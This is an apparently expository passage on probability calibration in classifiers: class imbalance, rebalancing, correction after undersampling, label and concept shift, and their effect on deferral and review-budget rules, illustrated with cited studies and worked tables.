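Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes and measured both their accuracy and the quality of their probabilities. Sarkar thinned out the training set until the largest class had 30 times as many examples as the smallest, but kept the validation and test sets roughly balanced. The networks were trained with different losses, with five runs for each loss.

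The comparison includes logit adjustment built into the loss and class-balanced cross-entropy, which counts errors on rare classes more heavily. The other losses are LDAM, which requires the network to separate rare classes by a wider margin, and CAPM, one of three losses Sarkar tested. Besides ECE, Sarkar reports two scores that penalise uninformative probabilities as well as miscalibrated ones. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of −ln of the probability given to the true class, and the *Brier score* is the squared error used to compute Brier skill, summed over the classes. Lower is better for both. The first row below gives the values for a model that assigns 10% to every class.

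| Training loss | Balanced accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (10% for every class) | 0.100 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.042 |
| CAPM | 0.163 | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.035 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 0.628 | 1.158 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| LDAM | 0.613 | 1.663 | 0.719 | 0.376 |

CAPM and cross-entropy had the lowest ECE because their networks had low confidence and were rarely right. They classified only about 16% of the test cases correctly, and their NLL and Brier scores were almost those of a model that ignores the input. Logit adjustment was almost four times as accurate and halved the NLL, but its ECE was slightly higher, so choosing by ECE alone would favor CAPM and cross-entropy.

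The size of the gap may be partly due to how Sarkar selected networks. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest NLL on the balanced validation set. A network that learns the training skew tends to score worse on balanced data, so for plain cross-entropy this rule may have picked a barely trained network. The warning about ECE applies even if this explains part of the gap.

### Rebalancing a training set on purpose

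Resampling and loss weighting instead remove the skew before or during training. Resampling either discards majority cases (*undersampling*) or adds minority cases (*oversampling*). For an ideal model, counting errors on one class ten times as heavily has the same effect as training on ten times as many examples of that class. If the rare class is still rare when the model is used, the model overstates its probability, as the clinic's classifier did.

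Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested how much damage rebalancing does. They simulated patients with 8 or 16 measurements each, with the event of interest occurring in 50%, 20% or 2% of them. The training sets were 0.5, 1 or 2 times the minimum size given by a standard formula. Each of the 18 resulting scenarios had 2,000 data sets and a validation set ten times the size of the training set.

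For every data set they built 30 models by combining six algorithms with five ways of preparing the data: leaving it unchanged, random undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a cleaning step that deletes cases whose label disagrees with most of their neighbours. The algorithms were logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost (boosted trees), and RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which both undersample internally.

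When 20% of patients had events, the four ordinary algorithms were well calibrated on unaltered data. Every rebalanced model overestimated risk except the random forest with random oversampling. With no other data preparation, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median calibration intercepts of −1.27 and −1.3. A drop in the event rate from 50% in training to 20% in testing would by itself produce an intercept of −ln 4, or −1.39, so label shift explains most of the error.

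When 2% of patients had events, all models had calibration problems. The calibration of the four ordinary algorithms, trained on unaltered data, varied widely between data sets, but only these four had calibration intercepts centred on zero. Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 without rebalancing and between 0.15 and 0.19 with it. According to Carriero and colleagues, a model that assigns everyone a risk of zero also scores 0.02.

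Rebalancing improved ranking too little to make up for this, and the effect depended on the algorithm. With 2% events, it raised the AUC of support vector machines and random forests, lowered that of XGBoost, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, and left that of logistic regression unchanged except where undersampling lowered it. Undersampling discards most of the information in such data. One of the 2% scenarios had 1,797 training patients, about 36 of them with the event, so a balanced sample keeps only about 72 patients.

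Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by adding a constant to its log-odds, the kind of correction that worked for EchoNext-Mini. This removed the average overestimation and made the Brier scores similar. It did not change the calibration slopes, which the oversampling methods had lowered in the 2% scenario. Even after recalibration, rebalanced data seldom gave better calibration than unaltered data. The exceptions were undersampling with support vector machines or random forests, and random oversampling with random forests.

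They repeated the comparison on real data, predicting death within 90 days of admission to intensive care. They developed the models on 976 patients, of whom 166 died, and validated them on 33,122 others. This time every rebalanced model overestimated risk, including the random forest with oversampling. The uncorrected random forest had the highest AUC. Both parts of the study used few measurements per patient, so the results may not carry over to images or text.

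### Correcting for undersampling

Some developers undersample because training on millions of cases takes too long, so they need to correct the skew afterwards. If undersampling keeps a fraction r of the majority class, it multiplies the odds of the rare class by 1/r, and the closed-form correction multiplies them by r. Platt scaling, a common alternative, learns the correction from data with the original class mix.

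Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, found a flaw in the way many people apply it. The traditional version fits a straight line to the model's probability p̂ instead of its log-odds:

true log-odds = a + b × p̂

The right correction for undersampling adds ln r to the model's log-odds, which grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Traditional Platt scaling instead uses a linear function of the probability, which can't go above a + b. Phelps and colleagues prove that it therefore cannot calibrate a model that learned its undersampled data perfectly, and in their simulations it severely underestimated the highest risks. Using the log-odds as the input solves the problem for a perfect model. The traditional version is exact for a model that pushes probabilities towards 0.5 in an S-shaped pattern, the error that Platt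 scaling was meant to fix.

They compared the methods on simulated cases with known probabilities. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when 2.08% of cases are positive and a million cases are available for calibration. The flexible curve is a *generalised additive model*, which here fits a smooth curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line.

| Original model | Closed-form correction | Platt on probability | Platt on log-odds | Flexible curve on log-odds |
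|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on its training data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pushes probabilities towards 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Right on average, with random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The closed-form correction is exact for a perfect model and by far the worst for an overconfident one, with a typical error more than twice the prevalence. The flexible curve comes close to the best result in every row. Phelps and colleagues recommend it unless there is reason to think that traditional Platt scaling would have suited the same model if it had been trained on all the data. With only 100,000 calibration cases and a prevalence of 0.22%, the flexible curve sometimes did clearly worse than a straight line, because there were few positive cases to learn its shape from.

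Traditional Platt scaling can also mislead developers choosing between models. After this scaling, the model that pushed probabilities towards 0.5 scored better than the perfect one. Developers would struggle to spot the problem from the usual scores, because the Brier scores of good and bad corrections often differed only in the fifth decimal place.

With random forests, the corrected probabilities can also depend on the forest's settings. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree usually keeps splitting its training data until every group contains a single class. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, used forests of 500 trees to predict wildfires started by people in a region of Alberta. Each case was one day in a 10 km by 10 km square, and only 0.06% of the training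 cases had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the cases without a fire, trained on data from 1996 to 2011, applied the closed-form correction and added up the probabilities for 2012 to 2016 to predict the number of fires. This number should hardly depend on the forest's settings, but the highest prediction was more than 40% above the lowest.

One cause was the number of measurements a tree may consider at each split. Considering more makes the trees more alike and the forest's probabilities slightly more extreme, and the correction magnifies small differences between probabilities near 1. In a simulation that kept 3% of the majority class, the highest probability was 0.984 in one forest and 0.952 in another. The correction reduced these to 0.649 and 0.373.

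The other cause was a bias in the trees themselves, opposite in direction to the one Wallace and Dahabreh describe. In simulations, single trees overestimated the share of positive cases by up to 23%, and more skewed data generally produced larger errors. In their 2025 paper on decision trees, Phelps and colleagues prove that trees overestimate this share in a simple setting where one of n cases is positive, its position is random and the measurements are evenly distributed. If the positive case has the highest or lowest value of some measurement, a single split isolates it, and the tree labels everything from the split to the edge of the range as positive. That region is on average 1.5 times as large as the one around a positive case in the middle.

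The two kinds of error cancel when there is only one measurement. When there are several, the tree picks one that puts the positive case at the edge if it can, so it overestimates on average. For 100 cases and ten measurements, the paper's formula gives an overestimate of about 8%.

The size and direction of the bias vary. With normally distributed measurements, the overestimate stayed below 4%. In some versions of the wildfire model, the predicted number of fires fell as the sampling rate rose, the reverse of the main result. Since the size and direction of the error aren't known in advance, Phelps and colleagues advise against the closed-form correction for forests trained on undersampled data and prefer methods that estimate the error from data.

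## When the relation between input and label changes

Class weights correct a model's probabilities only under label shift. They fail under concept shift, such as when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease or a website rewrites its rules. Concept shift usually changes the class prior too, so anyone who looks only at the share of positive cases can easily mistake it for label shift.

### Sources of concept shift

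New labelling instructions can change the labels without changing any input. For *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the platform RedNotes, which expert moderators graded on four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 posts without changing their content. A fine-tuned language model's precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, averaged over the four levels. Its recall, the share of posts at each level that it found, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model that repeated its old answers would do about as badly, since it would be right on 77% of the unchanged four fifths, or 62% of all posts, plus the few relabelled posts where an old error happened to match the new label. The team's own system, which labels a post by looking up similar past cases,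 lost less than two points on either measure because the team had updated the labels of the stored cases.

Medical definitions change in the same way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against three official definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals had trained the model on the first definition in the table.

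| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

A change in the prior alone would not have changed the AUC. The AUC varied from 0.85 to 0.94, so the definitions differ in which patients they count as well as how many. The ECE values are a poor measure of the size of the distortion because the model's score was not a probability, so a score of 60 out of 100 does not mean a 60% risk.

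Different annotators can disagree even under the same instructions. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), one reader relabelled findings in 150 chest X-ray studies and agreed only moderately with the dataset's own labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.502 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers deliberately chose studies with many model errors, so disagreement may be lower on ordinary studies. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), two raters marked organoids, small lab-grown clusters of tissue, in the same images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. A model trained on the stricter rater's labels would give borderline objects probabilities that are too low by the other rater's standard.

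The relation between input and label can also change while the labelling rule stays fixed. People with the same age, education and occupation may be more likely to earn above a given sum in one state than in another, because wages differ and the data have no column for local wages. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says such shifts are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts tabular data with computer vision, where the inputs usually change instead because people label images consistently. The chest X-ray and organoid results suggest that people do not label all medical and biological images as consistently.

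### Three shifts with the same new prior

Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B. In training, half the inputs are type A, of which 90% are positive, and half are type B, of which 10% are positive, so the class prior is 50%. In use, the prior falls to 18%, which can happen in at least three ways.

- Under label shift, 90% of positives and 10% of negatives are still type A. The share of type A is therefore 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4%.
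- Under covariate shift, the two types keep their rates of 90% and 10%. A prior of 18% then requires 10% of inputs to be type A, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
- Under one possible concept shift, half the inputs are still type A, but the rates fall to 33% and 3%, which average 18%.

| | Training | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | 50% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
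| Share of type A | 50% | 24.4% | 10% | 50% |
| Positives among type A | 90% | 66% | 90% | 33% |
| Positives among type B | 10% | 2.4% | 10% | 3% |
| Average probability after the label-shift correction | | 18% | 8.8% | 34% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The label-shift correction adjusts the model's outputs using only the old and new priors, so it gives 0.66 for type A and 0.024 for type B in all three cases. These are the true rates only under label shift. Under covariate shift, the model's original 0.9 and 0.1 were correct, and the correction makes them wrong. Under the concept shift, the model's 0.9 for type A is far too high, and the corrected 0.66 is still twice the true rate.

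Adding a single constant to the log-odds cannot correct the concept shift exactly, because the odds have to fall by a factor of about 18 for type A and about 3.6 for type B. A line through the two points has a calibration slope of 0.63, whereas the slope stays at 1 under the other two shifts.

### What the data reveal about the kind of shift

Without test labels, a developer can see only the share of type A, which fits more than one explanation. If that share is 24.4%, the prior is 18% under label shift and 29.5% under covariate shift. If it is 10%, the prior is 0% under label shift and 18% under covariate shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) states that prediction on the new data is clearly impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions are related.

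Under the concept shift in the example, the inputs and the model's outputs look exactly as they did in training, so no method that uses only unlabelled data can detect the shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes this point about its own method, which tracks how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Those contributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same too. Similarly, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) sorts shifts in medical images into changes of prevalence, changes of input and mixtures of both, with no category for changed labelling.

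Knowing the new prior from another source only partly helps. If the prior is 18% and half the inputs are type A, the developer can rule out pure label shift, which would require a prior of 24.4%, and pure covariate shift, which would require 10%. But any positive rates for the two types that average 18% fit the data equally well. The relation can also change without changing the prior. If type A fell to 70% positive and type B rose to 30%, the prior would still be 50%, and the developer would need labelled cases to detect the error.

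Labels from both settings can show that p(y|x) has changed, but not why. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a student thesis (Ianatchkova, 2026), separates a patient's true state from the assigned label. *Annotation shift* is then a change in how the true state leads to that label. For example, a radiologist whose standards haven't changed might grade the same disease differently because it looks different on a new scanner. The true state is usually unknown, so observed data alone can't prove annotation shift.

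Ianatchkova trained a network to tell apart two sets of hip X-rays graded for osteoarthritis. The sets contained the same images, but one counted grade 2 and above as positive and the other counted grade 1 and above. The network was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When Ianatchkova blurred one set and reduced its contrast, the network was right every time. But it was right only 53% of the time when she removed 80% of the grade 0 images from one set, so a check on the inputs can also miss a large change in prevalence.

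The thesis therefore also compares the direction of errors by training a model on each set and testing it on the other. If the labelling standards differ, one model should call too many cases positive and the other too few. On the hip images, the share of cases called too high minus the share called too low was 0.18 in one direction and −0.02 in the other, compared with 0.12 for a model tested on its own set. The expected difference appeared, but it was small. In a simulation, a change in how the disease showed up in the inputs produced a partly similar pattern even though the labelling stayed the same.

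A new scanner may be easier to correct for than a new labelling standard. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, matched the distribution of a breast-screening model's scores on a new scanner to the distribution on a reference scanner, without using labels. On one scanner this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, where the index was already about 0.6, it made almost no difference. The method relies on the scores changing while the patients stay similar. After a concept shift like the one in the example, the scores don't change, so the method has no difference to correct.

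### Calibration slopes at new hospitals

External validation, which tests a model on labelled patients from elsewhere, gives the most direct evidence on these shifts. Some results look like a pure change of prior. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The slope stayed near 1, at 1.133, but the intercept fell to −1.043, so the model overstated everyone's risk by a similar amount in log-odds. Its AUC barely changed. Such a result supports adding a constant to the model's log-odds but doesn't prove label shift. The slope would also be 1 if the rates in the A/B example had fallen to 35.3% and 0.7% with the inputs unchanged, because the odds for both types would have fallen by the same factor.

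Other models have a wrong slope as well as a wrong average. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a random forest to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They trained it on 212 patients in Nanjing, 32 of whom had the outcome, and tested it on other patients from the same hospital and patients from a second one. The *observed-to-expected ratio* is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities, so a value below 1 means the model overstates risk.

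| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (events) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| Event rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.129 | 0.613 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| High-risk group, predicted | 40.8% | 68.2% |
| High-risk group, observed | 75.0% | 37.2% |

The event rates are almost equal, so correcting for the prior would change very little. The low slope is not evidence of concept shift, because it was nearly as low at the original hospital. The more likely cause is that the model learned from 32 events and is overconfident. It gave about two thirds of its training patients a risk of 0.3% or less.

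The model's average predicted risk more than tripled from the first hospital to the second, while the event rate stayed the same. At the second hospital, 23.8% of patients had a mutation in the TERT promoter, one of the model's strongest predictors of high risk, compared with 2.2% of the test patients at the first. If the model had been right about the risk associated with the mutation and only the inputs had changed, the event rate would have risen along with the predictions.

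The model may exaggerate the mutation's effect, since only 16 training patients had it. Alternatively, the same patient may have been less likely to be recorded as having an event at the second hospital. The study counted any diagnosis during follow-up, and median follow-up there was 16 months, against 33 months or more in Nanjing. Identical patients have fewer recorded events when follow-up is shorter, which in effect changes the definition of the outcome. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

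With so few events, the slopes are also uncertain. *External validation and cross-center transportability of phenotypic age acceleration and laboratory frailty* tested four models of death after surgery in a group with 23 deaths. The models' slopes ranged from 1.22 to 4.38, but all four confidence intervals included 1. One interval ran from 0.09 to 5.13, so that model could be severely overconfident or severely underconfident.

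Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, compared more pairs of populations, using five datasets from different countries in which 16% to 61% of patients had dengue. They trained a model on each dataset to predict dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count. After they matched age ranges, correcting for label shift with the true prevalence of each test set improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data. In the other eight, even the exact prior did not help, so the datasets must have differed in some other way or the original probabilities were poor. The studies also enrolled different patients. One took children within 72 hours of falling ill, and another took people of all ages with up to 21 days of fever and a suspected bloodstream infection. The patients without dengue probably had different illnesses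 in the two studies, which breaks the label-shift assumption.

### Recalibrating under weaker assumptions

Banks often have an estimate of the new overall default rate (the prior) before they know which borrowers will default (the labels). *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that there is no unique way to adjust a model's default probabilities so that they average the new rate, because each method implies its own assumption about how the data have shifted.

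The simplest method multiplies every probability by the same number and caps the result at 1. Another assumes *factorizable joint shift*, in which the frequency of each combination of input and label changes by a factor that depends on the input times a factor that depends on the label. Label shift and covariate shift are special cases, and in a 2026 follow-up Tasche describes the general case as one followed by the other. This second method multiplies all odds by a constant, like the label-shift formula, but chooses the constant so that the average corrected probability matches the new prior.

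Weaker still is *covariate shift with posterior drift*, which assumes only that some strictly increasing function turns the old probabilities into the new ones, so the ranking of cases survives. Many functions qualify. Tasche narrows them to a family with two unknown numbers, for example

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Matching the new prior gives one equation for a and b. Tasche gets the second by requiring the AUC to stay at its training value. The implied AUC is the AUC that a set of probabilities would have if they were correct, and it can be computed without labels.

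Tasche compared the methods on an invented portfolio with 17 credit grades, in which the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of grades changes substantially. The capital a bank must hold rises steeply while default probabilities are small and then levels off, so the table includes the average square root of the probabilities as a stand-in for required capital.

| Method | Implied AUC | Average probability | Average square root |
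|---|---|---|---|
| None (training probabilities) | 0.80 | 1% | 0.084 |
| Label-shift formula | 0.93 | 6% | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 0.93 | 5% | 0.142 |
| Multiplying and capping at 1 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.132 |
| Log-odds line with matched AUC | 0.80 | 5% | 0.192 |

The label-shift formula misses the 5% target because no mixture of the training defaulters and non-defaulters could produce the new distribution of grades. We can therefore test for pure label shift using the new prior, without labels. If the corrected probabilities don't average to that prior, either the label-shift assumption is false or the original probabilities were wrong. Capped scaling and factorizable joint shift hit the target, but they imply that the model now separates defaulters from non-defaulters far better than it did in training. Matching the AUC avoids that implausible improvement and gives a capital figure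 35% to 45% higher than those two methods do.

The portfolio has no true outcomes, so it shows how much the choice of assumption matters but not which method is right. A constant AUC is also an assumption. It holds under label shift, but in the A/B example covariate shift lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.74. Tasche also warns that the two equations may have no solution. They have none for the concept shift in that example, because with half the inputs of type A and a prior of 18%, the AUC can be at most 0.80, reached when type B has no positives. In that case, scaling gives 32% for type A and 3.6% for type B, and factorizable joint shift gives 35% and 0.7%. Both are much closer to the true 33% and 3% than the label-shift formula's 66% and 2.4%, but a developer could not have determined from unlabelled data which method to prefer.

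All of these methods assume that cases with the same old probability also have the same new one, which fails if the change affects only some of those cases. *A generalized approach to label shift* handles one such situation, in which the share of sick people changes differently at different ages while symptoms stay the same for a given age and disease status. Each age group then needs its own class weights. New labelling rules can be harder to deal with. If two posts have the same old score and a revised policy exempts only one of them, no function of that score can give both the right probability, and the model needs labels made under the new policy.

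## How wrong probabilities break a deferral rule

Chow's rule compares a probability with fixed thresholds, so if the model's odds are wrong by a constant factor, the thresholds are wrong by the same factor in odds. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.1 and an error has a loss of 1. The rule then sends a case to a person when the probability of the positive class is between 0.1 and 0.9. In the clinic, where the prior fell from 50% to 5%, the model's odds are 19 times the true odds. A true probability of 0.1 means odds of 1/9, so the model's odds are 19/9, a probability of 0.679. A true probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, so the model's odds are 171, a probability of 0.994.

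The rule should therefore defer cases that the model scores between 0.679 and 0.994, but it defers those between 0.1 and 0.9. It sends cases between 0.1 and 0.679 to reviews that cost more than they save, and it automatically labels cases between 0.9 and 0.994 "positive" when a person should have reviewed them.

### Counting the mistakes in 10,000 cases

To see how often each mistake happens, suppose the model works from a single score. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for negative cases and 2 for positive ones. The training data has equal numbers of both classes, so the correct log-odds there are 2 × score − 2, and the model has learned them exactly. In use, 500 of 10,000 cases are positive, and the reviewer is always right. The counts below are rounded expected values.

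| Stated probability | Cases | Positive cases | What the rule does | What it should do | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 4,386 | 9 | Answers "negative" | Answer "negative" | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.679 | 4,442 | 124 | Defers | Answer "negative" | 320 |
| 0.679 to 0.9 | 772 | 137 | Defers | Defer | 0 |
| 0.9 to 0.994 | 370 | 201 | Answers "positive" | Defer | 132 |
| Above 0.994 | 31 | 29 | Answers "positive" | Answer "positive" | 0 |

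The needless reviews cost 444 and prevent 124 errors, an average net loss of about 0.07 per review. There are far fewer unsafe automatic answers, but 169 of the 370 are wrong, so each costs about 0.36 more on average than a review would have.

| | Training mix, uncorrected | In use, uncorrected | In use, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 5,214 | 5,214 | 1,142 |
| Missed positives | 90 | 9 | 133 |
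| False alarms | 90 | 170 | 2 |
| All errors | 179 | 179 | 134 |
| Total cost | 701 | 701 | 249 |
| Automatic "positive" answers that are right | 96% | 57% | 95% |

Correcting the probabilities reduces the total loss by almost two thirds, mostly by removing reviews, but it also raises the number of missed positives from 9 to 133. This trade-off is right only because the example treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic that considers a missed disease much worse needs different thresholds, and it still needs correct probabilities to apply them to.

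The deferral rate is 52% before and after the shift, so a clinic that monitors only that rate would miss the problem. The number of errors doesn't change either. Both stay constant because the two classes mirror each other around a score of 1, so the same share of each class falls between the thresholds whatever the mix. In a real system the deferral rate would usually move somewhat. The shift shows more clearly in the share of automatic answers that are "positive", which falls from 50% to 8%, and in the share of reviewed cases that turn out positive, which falls from 50% to 5%. The clinic already has labels from the reviewed cases, and comparing them with the stated probabilities would quickly expose the problem.

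Label shift also affects deferral methods that don't estimate probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that Chow's rule requires only two yes-or-no decisions, whether the probability exceeds c and whether it exceeds 1 − c. They train classifiers that penalize the two kinds of error unequally to make these decisions directly. But such a classifier learns where the probability crosses the threshold in the training distribution, so after a label shift its boundaries are in the same wrong places as those found by thresholding estimated probabilities.

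According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues had shown that Chow's rule does poorly when probability estimates are badly off, and had proposed separate thresholds for each class. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests rules for when a system may answer. One test uses CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant, some of them outside what the assistant handles. Such requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When they made up 30% of the traffic, the precision of an unchanged rule fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting for the new mix restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The correction makes the system answer less here because the added requests are ones it should not answer, whereas in the 10,000 cases it saves reviews because the class that became more common is the one the model can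 safely answer.

### A fixed review budget

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers who can read only so many cases, rather than paying per review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies this setting along with two others, a fixed cost for each deferral and a limit on the error rate among answered cases. For two classes, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves that the best classifier under a cap on deferrals is also the best one under some fixed cost per deferral. A reviewer with time for 1,142 cases should therefore read the 1,142 about which a model with correct probabilities would be least confident.

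Label shift can change which cases a deferral budget sends to the reviewer, even though with two classes it doesn't change how cases rank by probability. The budget goes to the cases with the lowest confidence, and confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Suppose the model gives one scan a probability of 0.9 and another 0.2. Their stated confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, so the second scan goes to the reviewer first. But their true probabilities are 0.32 and 0.013, which makes the confidences 0.68 and 0.987, so the first scan is far more doubtful and should go first.

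In the 10,000 cases, a budget of 1,142 reviews gives these results:

| How the clinic picks the cases | How the model answers the rest | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stated confidence | Uncorrected | 1,082 |
| At random | Corrected | 358 |
| Lowest stated confidence | Corrected | 347 |
| Lowest corrected confidence | Corrected | 134 |

With corrected answers and no reviews, the model would make 405 errors. Reviewing the cases with the lowest stated confidence removes 57 of them, only slightly more than the 46 removed by reviewing random cases. Reviewing cases in the corrected order removes 270.

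Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a name to this kind of loss. They study *selective classifiers*, which answer some inputs and abstain on the rest, and compare each one with an ideal that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. A model that is right on 90% of all inputs would then make no errors until it answered more than 90% of them. They bound the gap between a real classifier and this ideal by the sum of five terms:

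- noise in the labels themselves;
- the limits of the model;
- *ranking error*, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

In the budget example with corrected answers, the ranking error is 213 errors (347 minus 134) among the 8,858 automatic answers, or 2.4 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot's main result is that calibration does little to reduce ranking error. A method that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale doesn't change the order of cases, so the system accepts the same cases as before. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The correction for label shift, by contrast, does reorder the confidences. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against calibration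 methods that learn a separate transformation for each class, because other researchers found that these worsen the ranking. That advice concerns adjustments fitted to improve calibration, so it doesn't settle how to handle a known change of prior.

Changes in the inputs can also disrupt the order. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap grew as they corrupted test images more severely, and also when they tested a cancer detection model on tissue from another hospital system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image models on corrupted images too. The accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero as the corruption got worse, and became negative for the most overconfident models. A negative gain means the model was more accurate on the images it gave up than on the ones it kept. Class weights would not fix this, because the class priors did not cause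 it.

### Three or more classes

Someone who knew the new prior could correct a two-class rule without changing the probabilities, by moving the thresholds to 0.679 and 0.994. With three classes, no set of confidence thresholds corrects the rule. Suppose classes A, B and C were equally common in training and now make up 90%, 9% and 1% of cases. Deferral still costs 0.1, so the rule is to answer when the confidence exceeds 0.9.

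| Stated A / B / C | Correct A / B / C | What the rule does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.00 | Defers | Answer A |
| 0.08 / 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 0.53 / 0.00 | Answers B | Defer |
| 0.00 / 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.01 | Answers B | Answer B |
| 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.06 / 0.33 | Answers C | Defer |

The model gives the same answer for the two middle inputs, with the same confidence of 0.92, but one answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right and the other is almost certainly right. The inputs differ in their runner-up class. A small probability for A should count for much more now that A is common, and a small probability for C should count for less. A confidence threshold treats the two inputs alike, even if each class has its own threshold. The last input is the most dangerous because the model is 96% confident in a class that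 is only half as likely as A.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes. Write m(x) for the probability that the model's answer to input x is right and e(x) for the probability that the expert's answer is right. Letting the model answer costs 1 − m(x) on average, and deferring costs c + 1 − e(x). Deferring is cheaper when

e(x) − m(x) > c

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, with a larger model in the role of the expert. They cap the share of cases deferred and show that, under mild conditions, each cap corresponds to some cost c, so the rule also works with a fixed deferral budget. With a perfect expert, e(x) is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's rule. They also show that the *regret*, the extra cost of a wrong decision, is the distance between e(x) − m(x) and c. In the clinic, automating a scan with a stated probability of 0.9 has a regret of 0.68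 − 0.1 = 0.58 if the reviewer is perfect.

The deferral rule does not correct the model's answers, which matters under label shift. If the clinic corrects only the decision to defer, the best band in the 10,000 cases runs from 0.5 to 0.994. Reviewers then read 1,897 cases and the total cost is 271, compared with 249 when the clinic also corrects the answers. Most of the gain from correction therefore comes from deferring the right cases.

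Small errors in the probabilities need not do much damage. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses lung nodules and passes doubtful ones to a specialist model. It proves that, if few cases lie close to a threshold, the average distance between stated and true probabilities limits the share of cases where the system's decision differs from the optimal one. According to the paper, the ECE can stand in for that distance under mild conditions, which exclude models that lump different patients together, such as one that gives everyone the same risk.

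The expert's probability of being right depends on the class mix too. Let a(k) be the share of cases in class k that the expert labels correctly, and assume that within a class this share is the same for every input. Then

e(x) = Σ q(k|x) a(k), summing over all classes k

Because q(k|x) changes with the class prior, e(x) changes too, unless the expert is equally accurate on every class. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum but replaces a(k) with the expert's chance of naming each class for that input.

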